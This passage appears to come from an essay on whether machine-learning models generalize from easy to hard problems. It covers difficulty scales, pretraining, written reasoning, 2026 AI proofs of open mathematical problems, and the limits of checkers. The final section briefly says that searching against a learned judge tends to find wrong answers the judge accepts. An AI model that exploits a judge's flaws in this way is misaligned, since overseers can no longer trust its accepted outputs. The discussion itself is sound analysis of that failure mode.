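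A failure to find an anchor can be detected, but only if the representation has a coordinate for the idea. Without one, the hard problem may be represented just like an easy one, and the model will give an answer anyway.

### Whether difficulty is an axis at all

One objection to both arguments is that they describe problems by coordinates, and difficulty has none. A list of 10,000 numbers would be too hard for a person with a pencil but not for an ordinary computer. Kordi and colleagues call difficulty relative and dependent on the model. They compare six studies, including their own, that disagree about whether easy or hard training data is better. Two of the studies rated difficulty by human standards, two by how models performed, and two by both.

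Difficulty also changes when the solver learns something. Improving substantially on $n^2$ for 3SUM had been an open problem for decades, but by November 2026 Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had a second algorithm that did so in about five pages, using simple subtraction tricks. Experts also misjudge how far away a solution is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

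Even a number in the problem statement can be a poor guide to how difficulty increases. In $k$-SUM, where $k$ numbers have to add up to zero, going from $k = 3$ to $k = 4$ is evidently a different kind of change from going from 4 to 5. Chan and colleagues refuted the standard assumption about the problem's running time for odd $k$. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could improve on that running time for $k = 3$ but not for $k = 4$.

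The objection seems right about mixed sets of questions. On the Rasch scale that Kordi and colleagues use, a two-point increase in difficulty always lowers the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But one question may be two points harder because the arithmetic is longer, and another because it depends on an obscure fact. Because a two-point difference can mean either, none of the assumptions can apply to it. An average over such questions could show transfer fading as the gap in difficulty grows, even if some kinds of difficulty transferred perfectly and others not at all.

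The objection is much weaker when we can name what changes as problems get harder. The length of a list, for example, is a measurable quantity that doesn't depend on who is solving the problem, and a network may or may not extrapolate to longer lists.

### What pretraining and written reasoning can add

A feature missing from the labeled easy problems may be present in a model's pretraining data, so the hard problem could fall within the range of what the model has seen.

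Pretraining can also supply an assumption about how a pattern continues. Aguilar and colleagues gave their sine data to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, without training it further. Its error outside the window was 8.9%, far lower than the network trained from scratch on raw inputs. But when the data came from the polynomial that resembles the sine, TimesFM still continued it as a sine, with an error of 99.8%. Pretraining apparently gave the model a default continuation, which helps only if the hard cases continue the same way.

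A pretrained model might instead provide coordinates in which harder problems lie in a simple direction. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of $x^2$ between 1 and 2 and tested them up to 10. Taking logarithms of the inputs and outputs turns this curve into a straight line. In those coordinates, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, had an error of 85.4% because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs. As with the planet data, the right coordinates were no help to a model that didn't continue the line. These small numerical tasks are only indirect evidence about language models and difficult questions.

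Written reasoning can reduce a hard problem to easy steps. A transformer could solve a long 3SUM list by writing out one addition or comparison at a time. With a fixed alphabet, the guarantee of length generalization covers only problems in TC0, and signposts extend it further. In both cases, Kraus and colleagues assume that the model trains on correct written solutions to short problems and solves long ones by repeating the same steps more times.

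When a problem needs a new idea, no written solution of the right form exists to train on. Each step of a proof may be easy to check once written, but choosing the steps can still be hard. If each of 50 steps has ten plausible options, there are $10^{50}$ sequences. The model then has to extrapolate its judgment of which steps are promising, and a structural assumption about the final answers gives little reason to expect that judgment to remain accurate.

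### AI proofs of open problems

AI systems nevertheless found proofs of this kind in 2026. For 3SUM, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the model instead developed an algorithm that undermines that hardness, first for average inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens without human input. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so the model can't have learned it from a label.

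This is consistent with the missing-feature argument, which concerns predicting an answer from labeled examples. Here the model searched for an argument, and it could build on a lot of earlier work. Schönhage published his identity in 1981 and Coppersmith his multiplication algorithm in 1982, and researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM into a problem about triangles in graphs. The main new step was to skip operations that aren't needed to compute the wanted entries. Anthropic similarly describes an earlier result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function as drawing on decades of prior research. Much of what looks like a new idea may therefore be a new combination of known parts. But as the table of identities shows, you can't always tell from the known results which combination works without trying it.

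Trying many combinations is useful only if one can recognize success. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a check accepts exactly the correct ones. The chance that $m$ attempts include at least one accepted answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts is correct is 99.3%, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt. The search can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't extrapolate correctly, as long as it gives the correct answer a probability that isn't too small. If $p$ is zero, no number of attempts helps. Every confirmed answer is also a correct label for a problem beyond the old training range, and the model can train on it.

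The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes one system that works this way. A language model proposes proof strategies, and the system checks each step in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It attempted 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved nine, a failure rate of about 97%. It also proved 44 other conjectures. The system is still useful because the check filters out the failures, whereas a predictor that failed this often would be worthless.

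Other results relied on search and checking to different degrees. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and that the result has been checked in Lean. For 3SUM, the formal check came only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had studied the algorithm and finished their paper.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an account according to which the proof took months of expert-guided work with the model Claude. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October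 came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore not evidence of what a model can do alone, though the OpenAI results come closer.

In the remark Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This seems plausible, but it covers only what can be tested definitely.

### Where nobody can check the answer

A slightly unreliable checker can be adequate for easy problems and useless for hard ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% of them are correct, and if it is right once in a million, about 0.01% are. More attempts would produce more accepted answers but would not increase the percentage that are correct.

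The judge's error rate probably won't stay at 1% either. If the judge learned from easy problems, it has to extrapolate too. If it has learned what a competent labeler would accept instead of what is correct, searching for answers that it scores highly will tend to find wrong answers that a labeler would accept.

Formal checking avoids this only for questions that people can state formally. For the Riemann hypothesis, Torres lists four things mathematicians had to establish. The first was whether the formal statement matched the informal one, which Lean can't settle by itself. Most questions about whether a research plan is sound or a policy will work have no formal statement.

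For those questions, a prediction beyond the labeled range depends on a structural assumption or on what the model learned in pretraining. If the hard cases differ only in size or in how familiar parts combine, researchers can at least state an assumption and test it on slightly harder cases. If solving the hard cases takes a new idea, researchers would need correct labels for some problems that involve it, perhaps by paying for much more expert work or by waiting to see how the predictions turn out.
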